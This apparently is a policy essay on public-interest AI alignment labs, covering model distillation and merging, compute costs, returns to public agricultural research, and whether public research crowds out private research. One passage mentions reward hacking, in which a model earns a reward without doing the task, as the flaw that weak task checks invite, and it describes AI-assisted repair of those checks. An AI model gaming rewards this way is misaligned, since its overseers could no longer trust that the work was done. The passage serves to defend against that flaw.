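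For alignment, the important change is that safety can become one specialty among many. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve teachers, including one for safety, one for human preferences and one for abstention (knowing when not to answer). Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher. If a coding task turns harmful halfway through, the student may learn from the coding teacher, which might have had little safety training. A small lab could study this problem with two or three specialist teachers.

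A public lab can afford the general fine-tuning and at least some specialists. A training run for the 9B terminal agent took one to two days on eight machines, or roughly 1,500 to 3,000 GPU-hours if each machine had the usual eight GPUs. Renting the simulated computers in which the agent practices would also cost about $3,150.

Merging is also practical at small sizes. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merged six specialists and kept 97.0% of their average gain over the starting model, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merges specialists without further training. It runs each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers, then calculates the merged weights directly, one layer at a time. In its tests, the merged model was more accurate on average than either of the two specialists it combined. Both methods require specialists that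 started from the same model.

Public-interest institutions can't run the frontier version of this training. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't all fit on the GPUs at once, so its developers keep copies in ordinary memory and load them as needed. Each teacher also needs its own reinforcement learning, often on long tasks.

A public lab can't simply hand a company a finished safety specialist model. Nvidia found that teacher models with substantially different training don't merge well, even within its own project. The data and tests behind the specialist would be more useful, because the company could use them to train a compatible model.

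Companies could make merging much easier to study by releasing their teacher models. Lambert and Timbers have asked Nvidia to do so, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) promises to release the five specialist models used in its experiments.

### Cheaper models and AI-assisted research

The cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. At the average rate, something that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in

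$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13}\approx 1.8\text{ years}$$

At the slower rate it would take three years. Small models have also improved quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

The fall in prices helps with the problem of missing behaviors, because a public lab can soon study abilities that only frontier models used to have. It should also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because six of the eight machines that trained the terminal agents were generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as running a finished model. But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, not training them, and prices can fall because companies accept lower profits. Frontier models also keep improving, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running a benchmark on the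 latest ones cost as much as before or more, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell.

AI now also does part of the research. Ivison and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate terminal tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in them. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 76.4% of the tasks for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for revealing the answer. Such flaws encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired the tasks. The 9B model scored 65.6 on Terminal-Bench Lite when trained on the repaired set, up from 59.8 with the unrepaired set. Checking more than 13,000 tasks by hand would have been too much work for a small team.

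The same project suggests that public labs don't always need a frontier model's help. The 9B model created and repaired a smaller set of 3,100 tasks by itself, and training on them brought its score to 62.0.

Companies have the same AI tools as public labs, often in stronger unreleased versions, and more compute for testing ideas. Suppose a public lab has 5 researchers and enough compute for 20 experiments a week, while a company has 500 researchers and enough compute for 10,000. If each researcher can set up one experiment a week, the company runs 100 times as many experiments as the lab. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, the company can run 5,000 a week. The lab can set up 50 but has compute for only 20, so the company now runs 250 times as many.

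The result changes if the experiments need little compute. If the public lab could run 50 of them, it would also become ten times as productive and keep pace. AI assistance therefore probably helps public labs most with designing small datasets and checking other people's work, and widens the companies' lead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Good judgment is still scarce for everyone. *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. This scarcity makes the people a public lab trains more valuable, though their expertise doesn't spread easily. Lambert says that both companies and nonprofits ask him for advice on post-training, but that he can't give much without spending 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe.

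### How to test transfer directly

Most of this evidence is indirect because nobody outside the companies can repeat a small-model experiment on a frontier model. For a direct test, a public lab and a company would need to work together. The lab would choose 20 changes to alignment training, such as adding advice conversations or removing suspect preference pairs. It would try each change on small models from a single family, at perhaps 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and publish its predictions for the large model before the company began testing the changes on it.

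The company would then make the same changes to a frontier model, first with the public lab's settings and again with a small, fixed budget for tuning. Comparing the two results would show whether a method works unchanged or needs adapting, and how much effort adapting it takes. An outside evaluator would test the models for behavior that the training data didn't directly cover.

The 20 changes should include some that failed on the small models, since otherwise the test would miss methods that work only on large ones. If results on small models did not help predict results on large ones, the predictions would get the direction of the effect right about 10 times out of 20, and would be right 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. The company should also run its usual reinforcement learning afterward and test again, because a safety gain that disappears at that stage would be of little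 use in the finished model.

A cheaper version could use open-weight models of several hundred billion parameters, without a company's help. It would show whether model size changes the findings, but not whether a frontier lab's private training does.

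## What public agricultural research returned

Even if a public lab's findings carry over to frontier models, they might not be worth what they cost. Economists have produced thousands of estimates of the return on public agricultural research. Most are high, and some are implausibly high.

### How economists value a better crop

Economists usually start an evaluation by estimating how much more a new variety yields than whatever farmers would otherwise have planted. They subtract the cost of any extra seed, fertilizer or water to find how much the cost of growing a ton fell. Then they estimate how much land farmers planted with the variety each year.

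When many farmers have lower costs, they grow more and the price falls. Consumers gain from the lower price. Farmers gain only if their costs fall by more than the price does, so those who don't adopt the variety lose. The total gain in a year is roughly

$$KPQ\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}Z\eta\right),\qquad Z=\frac{K\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\eta}$$

Here PQ is the value of the crop before the new variety, K is the fall in cost per ton as a share of the price, and Z is the resulting fall in the price. The elasticities η and ε measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price.

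Suppose a crop is worth $1,000 million a year and a new variety cuts costs by 10%. If the demand elasticity η is 0.5 and the supply elasticity ε is 1, the price falls by 6.7% and the total gain is about $102 million, of which consumers get $68 million and farmers $34 million. Doubling η would barely change the total but would split it evenly between consumers and farmers. Errors in the yield gain or the rate of adoption therefore affect the total much more than errors in the elasticities.

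The last step is to compare these yearly gains with the research spending behind them, much of it decades old. Most of the disagreement about returns comes from this step.

### Hybrid corn and the 700% return

The economist Zvi Griliches made the first formal estimate of these returns in *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), a study of hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Hybrid corn spread quickly once seed was available. Its share of US corn acreage rose from 0.1% in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008).

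Griliches asked what Americans would lose if hybrid corn disappeared. He assumed that hybrids yielded 15% more than the older varieties, which made the gain $341 million a year in 1955. Hybrid seed cost farmers an extra $93 million, leaving a net gain of $248 million. He assumed that this net gain would continue indefinitely.

He also counted the gains from earlier years. With interest at 10% a year, they had grown to $6,542 million by 1955, a sum that would provide an income of $654 million a year at the same rate. Public and private research spending since 1910, also with interest, came to $131 million. The annual return was therefore

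$$\frac{654+248}{131}\approx 6.9$$

or about 700%. For every dollar of accumulated research cost, in other words, hybrid corn provided an income of about $7 a year.

The 700% figure for hybrid corn research is not the rate at which the money grew. The USDA Economic Research Service explains that a dollar spent today that yields 50 cents a year forever, starting almost at once, earns a 50% return. Hybrid corn research would have earned 700% in that sense only if researchers had spent all the money at once and farmers had benefited immediately. But farmers planted very little hybrid corn for more than 20 years after the research began, and the 700% figure accounts for that delay with an interest rate of only 10% a year.

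Griliches also reported an internal rate of return of about 40% for hybrid corn research. This measure compounds past costs and benefits at the project's own rate of return, and he objected that it valued a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933 (quoted in Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2017, *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*). He preferred to value that dollar at what it could have earned in some other public investment. At 10% interest, the benefits of hybrid corn were worth about 69 times its research costs.

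### Why the choice of measure matters

All the usual measures rely on present values. If money can earn 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55 today, because $38.55 invested now would grow to $100 by then.

Suppose a government spends 1 on research now and gets nothing for ten years, then receives 1 a year in years 11 to 30. The internal rate of return is the interest rate r at which the present value of the benefits equals the cost:

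$$\sum_{t=11}^{30}\frac{1}{(1+r)^t}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 18\%$$

The benefit-cost ratio uses an interest rate from outside the project, here 5%:

$$\sum_{t=11}^{30}\frac{1}{1.05^t}\approx 7.7$$

The modified internal rate of return assumes that people reinvest the benefits at 5% until year 30, when they have 33.1. It is the steady yearly growth that would turn 1 into that amount:

$$33.1^{1/30}-1\approx 12\%$$

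The ordinary internal rate is higher because it is calculated as if people could reinvest every benefit at 18%. Farmers and shoppers who save a little money on corn can't invest it at that rate.

The measures can also rank projects differently. Suppose the government could instead spend 1 and receive 1.3 a year later, with no further benefits.

| | Internal rate | Modified rate over 30 years | Benefit-cost ratio at 5% |
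|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year in years 11 to 30 | 18% | 12% | 7.7 |
| 1.3 after one year | 30% | 6% | 1.2 |

The quick project has the higher internal rate but creates far less value. Rao and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they ranked 412 published evaluations by the internal rate and then by the modified rate, many moved by more than 100 places.

### Recalculating the published returns

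Estimated returns to agricultural research were already hard to believe more than a century ago, when the US Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson, asked his department to work out what its research had earned. The answer was nearly $1,000 a year for every dollar spent. *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D* (Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2000) retells a 1929 account in which Wilson told his staff to "cut it down to $500" because nobody would believe the real figure.

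Alston and colleagues collected 1,886 estimates of the return on agricultural research from 292 studies. After they dropped two estimates of more than 450,000% a year, the average was 81% a year and the median 44%. The estimates varied so widely that the average was a poor guide to the return on any particular kind of research.

Even the average internal rate of return is too high to be a real rate of growth. In a later collection of estimates, the mean was 67.6%. *Returns to Food and Agricultural R&D Investments Worldwide, 1958-2011* (Hurley, Pardey and Rao, 2014) applied that rate to the $4.1 billion that US public agencies spent on farm research in 2000. By 2050, that money would have grown to more than 6 million times the projected output of the world economy.

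Most studies don't report their costs and benefits year by year, so their published returns can't be recalculated directly with the modified rate. In *Recalibrating the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural R&D*, Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2012) estimated the missing yearly figures for studies that reported both an internal rate of return and a benefit-cost ratio. They assumed that costs and benefits each rise, level off and then fall, and used a computer search to find the pattern that best fitted both reported numbers.

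Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, then applied the approach to 2,242 evaluations from 372 studies. The median return fell from 39% a year to 9.8%. They concluded that this was still high enough to question the cuts many governments were making to public farm research. They also suggested that the old figures had harmed the case for funding because policymakers found them implausible.

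Rao, Hurley and Pardey found higher returns in a larger update from 2020, the final version of *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*. Across 2,126 estimates, the median modified rate was 16.4% and the median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4. The ratio is easier to interpret than the rate, because they assumed that people could reinvest benefits at 10%. A project that only just covers its costs therefore has a modified rate of 10%, so 16.4% should be compared with 10%, not zero.

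### The payoff to the international centers

Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, made the most thorough assessment of CGIAR, the network that includes the crop centers behind the Green Revolution. They found 363 estimates of its returns in 115 studies and could convert 203 of them, from 78 studies, into benefit-cost ratios at 5% interest. The ratios ranged from 0.6 to 230, with a median of 9.5. The median was 8.3 across 577 estimates for public research by developing countries themselves. After adjusting for differences between the studies, they put the return on both kinds of research at about 10 to 1.

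As one of two checks on this result, they added up the benefits in nine studies of very successful crop varieties, which came to $1,783 billion. They credited CGIAR with a quarter of that total and divided that share by the cost of the whole network from 1960 to 2010, which was $59.7 billion including all the unsuccessful research. This gave a ratio of 7.5.

The other check started from the growth in farm productivity in developing countries, meaning the growth in output that added land, labor and other inputs don't explain. If public research caused half of that growth, the benefits were 9.6 times the cost of all public farm research in those countries, including CGIAR's. The agreement with the main estimate is only limited support for it, because the team chose the one-half share. If research caused only a quarter of the growth, the ratio would be 4.8.

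*Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022), the journal version of an earlier commissioned report, kept the report's overall estimate of about 10 to 1. The SoAR Foundation, which commissioned the report, had an interest in a high number. In the foreword to a summary, *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020), it describes itself as an advocacy group for public agricultural research.

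Some newer estimates are lower. A 2018 study of 71 low- and middle-income countries by Nin-Pratt and Magalhães, described in the 2020 report by Alston and colleagues, found an average benefit-cost ratio of 4 and a modified rate of 6%. Unlike many earlier studies, it allowed for long delays and for research done in other countries.

Returns don't seem to have fallen over time, though they might have if breeders had already made the easy discoveries. A 2019 analysis found recent returns as high as ever, according to a co-author of the report interviewed on the website of CIMMYT, CGIAR's wheat and maize center.

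### Decades of delay, and benefits that cross borders

Agricultural research takes years to produce benefits. In the evaluations that Rao and colleagues examined, benefits began on average 6 years after a project started and continued until about year 31. Many economists still underestimate the delay, according to *Research Lags Revisited*, an analysis of US agriculture. A study that looks back only 15 years credits recent spending with gains that came partly from much older work. The 2000 meta-analysis by Alston and colleagues found that studies that left out older research in this way tended to report higher returns.

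Research also benefits people far from where it takes place. Rao and colleagues cite work on US public farm research from 1949 to 2002 for its internal rate of return of 22.7% and modified rate of 9.9%. The same work also measured benefits across state lines. On average, a state's research produced benefits within that state worth 21 times its cost, or 32 times when benefits to other states were included. About a third of the benefit therefore went to people whose state had not paid for the research. A state legislature that considered only its own residents would ignore that share, which is one argument for federal funding.

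The effect across national borders can be just as large. Americans gained enough from growing CGIAR's wheat and rice varieties to cover the costs of the entire network, according to a 1996 study cited by Alston and colleagues. Their ratio of 10 to 1 leaves out such gains in rich countries. But spillovers can also inflate an estimate if researchers ignore work from abroad and credit all of a country's progress to its own scientists.

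### Are the returns overstated?

Evaluators may prefer to study successes. Only 22% of 235 estimates for CGIAR covered a whole institution or program, and agencies tend to commission evaluations when their funding is under threat. Comparing the gains from a few successes with the cost of everything, as the nine-study check did, deals with most of this problem. Raitzer's earlier analysis of CGIAR used the same approach with stricter rules about which studies to trust. It found ratios from 1.9 to 17.3, so the benefits exceeded the costs even at the lowest estimate.

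Estimated returns are also lower for whole breeding programs than for single projects. Global Agriculture's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* reports internal rates of return of 9 to 31% for national crop-breeding programs, and explains that studies of individual varieties usually leave out the cost of building up the germplasm, the collection of plant material breeders start from.

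Deciding who deserves the credit is harder. A new wheat variety may have one parent from an international center, another from a national program, and grandparents from several other countries. One rule gives half the credit to whoever made the final cross, a quarter to the breeders of the parents, an eighth to those of the grandparents, and so on. Other studies split the credit equally between CGIAR and national programs, although national programs spend about 15 times as much. If CGIAR got all the credit for the varieties in the nine large studies, its ratio would be 30 instead of 7.5.

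Companies' own research also contributed to these returns. The USDA Economic Research Service's *A Critical Assessment of Estimates of Social Returns to Agricultural Research* reports that one estimate of the return fell from 58% to 49% once it included private research spending. This comparison doesn't measure whether public research also changes how much companies spend on research.

Even the hybrid corn estimate is open to dispute. In *The political economy of hybrid corn*, Berlan and Lewontin (1986) argue that many of the gains credited to hybrids came from fertilizer, machinery and a huge public breeding effort that might have worked as well with ordinary corn. They point out that early trials in Iowa showed an advantage of only 7 to 11%, and that wheat yields grew faster than corn yields from 1937 to 1945 without hybrids. At a 10% advantage, the net annual gain Griliches calculated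 would shrink by more than 40%, because the extra cost of seed would stay the same. The research would still have paid for itself many times over. But if ordinary breeding could have done equally well, most of the benefit is due to public breeding in general rather than to hybrids.

Most estimates also leave out environmental damage, such as water pollution from the fertilizer that many modern varieties need, and some environmental benefits, since higher yields allow farmers to grow the same amount of food on less land. Nobody has a reliable total for either. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the net damage would have to cancel 90% of the benefits before the research stopped being worthwhile, compared with about half at Raitzer's lowest ratio.

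After all these corrections, the return could easily be half of what the main studies report, but public crop research would still be a good investment.

### What carries over to alignment research

The ratio of 10 to 1 does not forecast the returns from public AI labs. Crop research has a product that people weigh and sell, but there is no market price for a harmful answer that a model didn't give, and nobody can observe a rare disaster that alignment research prevents.

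Alignment techniques also have a much shorter useful life than crop varieties. DPO began to decline about 20 months after it was published, and developers needed about five of those months to learn how to use it. A five-month delay would hardly matter for a wheat variety that farmers grow for 15 years.

Suppose a technique costs 1 and is useful for only two years, starting a year from now. To match the benefit-cost ratio of 7.7 in the crop example, it would have to be worth about 4.1 a year instead of 1. Its internal rate of return would then be about 390%, compared with 18% for the crop project, even though both create the same value per dollar. Evaluators of AI research should therefore be especially wary of internal rates of return.

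A technique may still have value after people stop using it, as an old wheat variety does when breeders use it as a parent. Lessons from DPO, for example, may have helped developers with the methods that replaced it. Dividing the credit would be at least as hard as it is for wheat, because AI models have no pedigree that an outsider can check.

The agricultural evidence is also thinnest for basic research, which companies have the least reason to fund. Only 16 of the 2,049 internal rates of return in the collection that Hurley and colleagues describe were for basic research alone. Their median was 30%, compared with 44% for applied research, but the difference means little because there are so few estimates and the benefits of basic research are so hard to trace.

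Spillovers are probably larger for AI than for agriculture. A wheat variety bred for Mexico may do badly in Canada, but a training recipe works in any country, even if it doesn't suit every model. A government that funds a training recipe should therefore expect much of the benefit to go abroad, some of it to its own companies' competitors.

A public lab could still estimate part of its return by measuring the compute it saves others, as in the earlier example of five labs training similar models. A funder could collect actual figures from the labs that used its recipes, add up the savings from its few best-documented releases, and compare the total with the lab's entire budget, including failed projects. If the savings exceeded the budget, the lab would have paid for itself even without counting safety gains. Otherwise, the safety gains would have to make up the difference.

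## Whether public research displaces private research

The fourth premise in the case for public-interest labs is that public money mostly adds to private research instead of replacing it. If companies would soon have done the same work themselves, a free recipe could save them a lot of compute but add little to the world's knowledge. Economists have tested this premise since the 1950s on defense contracts, small-business grants, medical research and university science. Their findings range from public funding fully displacing private research to strongly encouraging it, partly because they have studied very different kinds of public research.

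### How displacement works

Crowding out is a fall in private research caused by public research. A simple measure is the change in private research for each extra unit of public research:

$$c=\frac{\text{change in private research}}{\text{change in public research}}$$

If a government spends an extra $10 million on research and companies cut their own research spending by $10 million, c is −1. This is full displacement, because total spending stays the same. If companies change nothing, c is 0. If they spend more, c is above 0, which economists call complementarity. Values between −1 and 0 mean partial displacement. At −0.4, for example, the extra $10 million adds $6 million to the total.

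Many studies instead report an elasticity, the percentage change in private research when public research rises by 1%. The same elasticity can correspond to different amounts of private money, depending on how much companies already spend relative to the government. Suppose the government spends $100 million in a field and companies spend $400 million. With an elasticity of 0.5, an extra $10 million of public money brings in $20 million of private money, so c is 2. If companies spent only $50 million, the extra $10 million would bring in $2.5 million, and c would be 0.25.

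Public funding displaces private research most obviously when it pays for a project that a company would have funded anyway. Officials have reason to choose such projects even when the program is meant to avoid them, because promising projects make the program look successful and are also the ones companies want to fund.

Public research can also make researchers more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' wages, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. Mining and civil engineers got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a newspaper-style column about the study. Training a scientist takes years, so in the short run a government that wants more research mostly bids for existing scientists,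 and companies that get no public money have to pay the higher wages too. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50% too high.

This kind of displacement is easy to miss in spending figures. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, $60 million of it on pay, and wages rise by 5%. The same research now costs $103 million. If the company pays the extra $3 million, the statistics show an increase in private research, although the company is doing no more research than before. If it keeps its budget at $100 million, the statistics show no change, although it can afford about 3% less research.

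Finally, public results can compete with a company's product. A company that hoped to charge for an invention earns less if a public institute gives away something similar, or if a startup brings a university's version to market.

But public results can also make private research more productive. A new method, a new tool or more trained people can make a project worth attempting when it wasn't before. The value of c depends on whether this spillover outweighs the other effects.

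### When the money goes to companies

The standard review of the early evidence is *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* by David, Hall and Toole (1999; journal version 2000). In 11 of the 33 sets of results they collected, public research displaced private research on balance. Displacement was much more common in studies of individual companies or parts of companies (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

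Results for industries and countries may make public research spending look more favorable to private research spending than it is. A scientific breakthrough can lead both the government and companies to spend more in the same field, without either causing the other's increase. Rising wages also push up both totals.

David and colleagues complained that most researchers had not adequately specified their "experiment", meaning which policy would change and what they would compare it with. Giving one company a contract is a different experiment from doubling a national research budget. One contract won't change wages across the economy, and a study of the company that receives it won't capture what its competitors do.

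In an early study by Blank and Stigler, the result depended on which companies were compared. Among 1,564 American manufacturers in 1951, those with government contracts had proportionally fewer scientists on private research, which looks like displacement. When Blank and Stigler included only companies that did some research, this apparent displacement almost disappeared. Among companies with more than 5,000 employees, contracts were associated with more private research.

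The best-known finding of full displacement comes from *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000). Wallsten studied the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which US agencies give part of their research budgets to small companies. Companies that already do a lot of research win more grants, so simply comparing winners with losers would attribute to the grants research that was happening anyway. Wallsten avoided this problem by using the size of each agency's budget for the program. An agency must spend the whole budget, so a larger budget leads to more awards regardless of the companies' quality.

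*The R&D Boondoggle*, his own account, describes data on 513 companies that applied from 1990 to 1992. Each award was worth about $500,000 and was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending, so c was roughly −1. But only publicly traded companies had to reveal their research spending, which left 81 observations for this calculation. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 16 cents to nearly $2 of displacement per dollar, so the study is good evidence of some displacement but weak evidence that it was complete.

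The program's rules probably contributed. They required officials to choose proposals partly for their commercial potential, much as a private investor would. Official evaluators then asked the winners whether their products had sold, but their answers couldn't show whether the companies had needed the money.

Becker's *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, which mainly surveys work published after 2000, finds that subsidies typically stimulate private research, whereas earlier studies often found displacement. Researchers had also begun to compare subsidized and unsubsidized companies more systematically. The effect seems to depend on the size of the subsidy. In one study of rich countries that Becker describes, the response of private research rose with the level of subsidy and then fell, and subsidies increased private research at some levels but reduced it at others.

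In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used defense research to test whether public research causes changes in private research. They followed 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. They divided the changes in each country's total defense research among its industries in fixed shares. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks drive most of those changes, so the resulting figures depend little on which industry has the most promising ideas.

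A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5% in private research. In the US aerospace industry, $3,026 million of defense research in 2002 led to an estimated $1,948 million of private research, or about 64 cents for each dollar. Public funding also increased private research in data on French companies, though the estimate for French industries was smaller. Other defense purchases and military pay did not predict private research, which suggests that companies were responding to the research money rather than to expected military orders.

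All of this money paid for research inside companies. When Moretti and colleagues added subsidies for universities and government labs to their analysis, they found no significant effect on companies' research. But they included these subsidies only as a control, without the same effort to isolate cause and effect, so this is not strong evidence that public labs make no difference. We therefore can't infer much about a lab like Ai2 from the encouraging figure for defense contracts.

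### When the money goes to universities and public institutes

Medical research provides the most favorable evidence for public labs. An early study by Toole, which David and colleagues describe, compared public and private spending in seven areas of medicine. Drug companies did more research in areas where public basic research had grown, with an elasticity of about 0.5. The increase came only six to eight years later, so a study that looked only at the next year or two would have missed it.

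*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research. The NIH scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality, so luck largely decides which are funded. A research area where seven of ten applications near the cutoff were funded received a windfall compared with an area where only three were. The study used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding on later patents.

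An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 more company patents there. The count included patents that cited no NIH-funded work, so the total would not have risen if public research had simply replaced private research. But the margin of error just reaches zero, so there may have been no increase. About half the patents that came from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, which suggests that companies found uses the funders had not planned.

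Patent counts don't measure research spending, though, since public results might let a company produce more patents with a smaller budget. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this, so their study is evidence against complete displacement of *results* but doesn't show how much companies spent.

*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the published knowledge, trained people and inventions that universities produce, since companies may respond differently to each. This distinction is important for AI. The team followed 3,372 publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015. They measured published knowledge by papers in the scientific fields where a company had been publishing, trained people by doctoral dissertations that resembled its patents, and inventions by university patents in its areas of technology.

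To isolate cause and effect, the study used changes in the party makeup of the congressional subcommittees that set federal research agencies' budgets. These changes happen for reasons unrelated to the promise of a technology. They also affected each company differently, because companies depend on different fields and those fields depend on different agencies.

| A typical large increase (one standard deviation) in | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed |
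|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| Published knowledge | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Trained people strongly encouraged private research, but university patents strongly displaced it. Arora and colleagues suspect that startups used these patents to compete with established companies, whose market value also fell. Together, the two effects reduced company patents by an average of about 1.5% a year between 1986 and 2015.

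The weak response to published papers is evidence against the idea that free knowledge will spread by itself. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) compares it to the chef Thomas Keller, who published the recipes of his restaurant, the French Laundry, without putting it out of business, because readers still lacked the restaurant's cooks. The comparison also applies to training recipes, although code and data leave less to the user's skill than a cookbook does.

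The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, makes more cautious claims about papers. It reports little "direct contemporaneous response" to them on average, but stronger complementarity in the life sciences and among companies near the technology frontier. Papers could still matter after a long delay, or through the students who learn from them.

### Why the answers differ

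These studies mostly don't contradict each other. Wallsten studied grants for projects that private investors might also have wanted to fund, so the grants were likely to replace private money directly. Moretti and colleagues studied military research, which companies would often have had little reason to fund on their own, but which can leave them with equipment and skills they can reuse. The findings of −1 and 0.64 could therefore both be right.

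The effect also depends on the industry. A drug company can patent a medicine that builds on a public discovery, so free knowledge about a disease raises the value of the company's research without giving competitors the finished product. For this reason, public research may be unusually likely to encourage private research in medicine, and Arora and colleagues warn against generalizing from medicine to other industries. Even in the life sciences, they found that university patents reduced companies' patents, though not the number of papers that companies published.

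Strong companies also seem to respond differently from weak ones. Arora and colleagues counted a company as being at the technology frontier if it ranked in the top tenth that year for patents that combined technologies in new ways. University patents reduced patenting by other companies but had almost no effect on patenting by frontier companies. That comparison is partly circular, because a company has to produce many patents to count as a frontier company. The results for scientific papers avoid most of this problem, and they still show an effect on frontier companies less than half as large as the effect on other companies.

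### Basic research and finished varieties

Agricultural economists, among them Fuglie and Toole (2014) and Wang, Xia and Buccola (2009), have asked the same question about farm research. The usual view in the field is that public basic research encourages companies to do more research of their own, while public work on finished products is more likely to replace company research.

In plant breeding, a public research station that releases an inbred line of corn gives seed companies a parent for their own hybrids. The companies still have to find a good line to cross it with, test the result in different climates and sell the seed, and a better parent makes that work more worthwhile. But a station that releases a finished wheat variety gives farmers an alternative to what a company was planning to sell. A study of how plants resist disease is further from the market than either, and every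 breeder can use it.

These effects are hard to see by comparing crops, because public breeders often work on crops that companies neglect. If a crop has a lot of public research and little private research, companies may never have wanted to invest in it. The same problem arises in the history of industrial research. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that large companies near the technological frontier were especially likely to invest in science where American universities lagged behind. Those companies may have done less if the universities had been stronger, or they may simply have been filling a gap.

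A study of why safety training fails to carry over to new situations is basic research. In an open recipe, the preference data, training environments and checkpoints are like inbred lines, which others can use to breed something better. The finished assistant is like a finished variety, which people can use as it is. If the pattern in agriculture holds for AI, the assistant is the part most likely to displace private work, and the rest of the recipe is more likely to encourage it.

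### What a free recipe does to a company's own alignment work

None of these studies measured alignment research. Outsiders can't easily repeat them for alignment because frontier labs don't regularly report what they spend on it, let alone on particular techniques. So nobody can give a value of c for open recipes, and the case has to rely on reasoning about how each form of displacement would work.

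Direct replacement is less likely than in the small-business program because a grant to a nonprofit or university doesn't cover a company's expenses. It could still happen when companies contribute to a public fund. OpenAI, for example, might otherwise have spent its contribution to the UK's Alignment Project on its own alignment research. In that case, the fund would have moved some research from a company to outside groups without increasing the total, although more of the results would probably become public.

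Public labs are also too small to raise researchers' wages much, since the frontier labs spend so much more.

Competition from free models probably doesn't worry the frontier labs, because few of their customers would switch to a much weaker model. Smaller companies that sell training data or help others with post-training are more exposed. A customer who can download Tülu 3's data for free has less reason to buy similar data.

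The more serious worry is that a frontier lab might settle for a free technique that is worse than the one it would have developed. Suppose a lab can develop a technique that is worth V to it, at a cost of C. A public lab then releases a recipe that provides part of that value, F, for free. The company will now develop its own version only if the extra value exceeds the cost:

$$V-F>C'$$

Here C′ is the cost of developing the better version with the free recipe available. Suppose V is 12, C is 10 and F is 5. Before the release, the lab would have developed the technique for a net gain of 2. If the recipe doesn't reduce the cost of the better version, the lab would now have to spend 10 to gain another 7, so it uses the free version instead. Its net gain rises from 2 to 5, but its model may be less well aligned than if the public lab had done nothing.

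If the recipe instead cuts the cost of the better version from 10 to 4, the lab will spend 4 to gain 7. It ends up with the better technique and saves money. Displacement is therefore most likely when a release is good enough to use but does little to help labs make something better. This is a reason for public labs to publish their data, code and failed experiments, and not just a finished safety filter or model.

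A fall in private spending is also not always bad. Suppose five companies would each have spent 10 on secretly developing the same technique. Instead, a public lab spends 10 to develop it and publishes it, and each company spends 2 to adapt it. Public spending rises by 10 and private spending falls by 40, so c is −4, far worse than full displacement. But most of the private spending that disappeared would have gone to duplicated work. All five companies still have the technique, everyone else can use it too, and the total cost has fallen from 50 to 20.

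The effect then depends on what the companies do with the money they save. They might spend it on unsolved alignment problems or on making their models more capable. If all five rely on the same free recipe, they may share a hidden flaw, whereas five separate attempts would probably have failed in different ways. A company that stops doing its own alignment research may also lose the people who could tell whether others' methods work.

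Stanford's DPO is a mildly encouraging example. Meta adopted the free method for Llama 3 and continued its own work on preference training, though nobody outside Meta knows what the company would have done without DPO.

AI companies also expanded their research while universities were publishing freely. Arora and colleagues cite figures showing that companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning grew from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. This fits the idea that frontier companies keep doing research when public science is plentiful, though it can't show that public science caused the growth.

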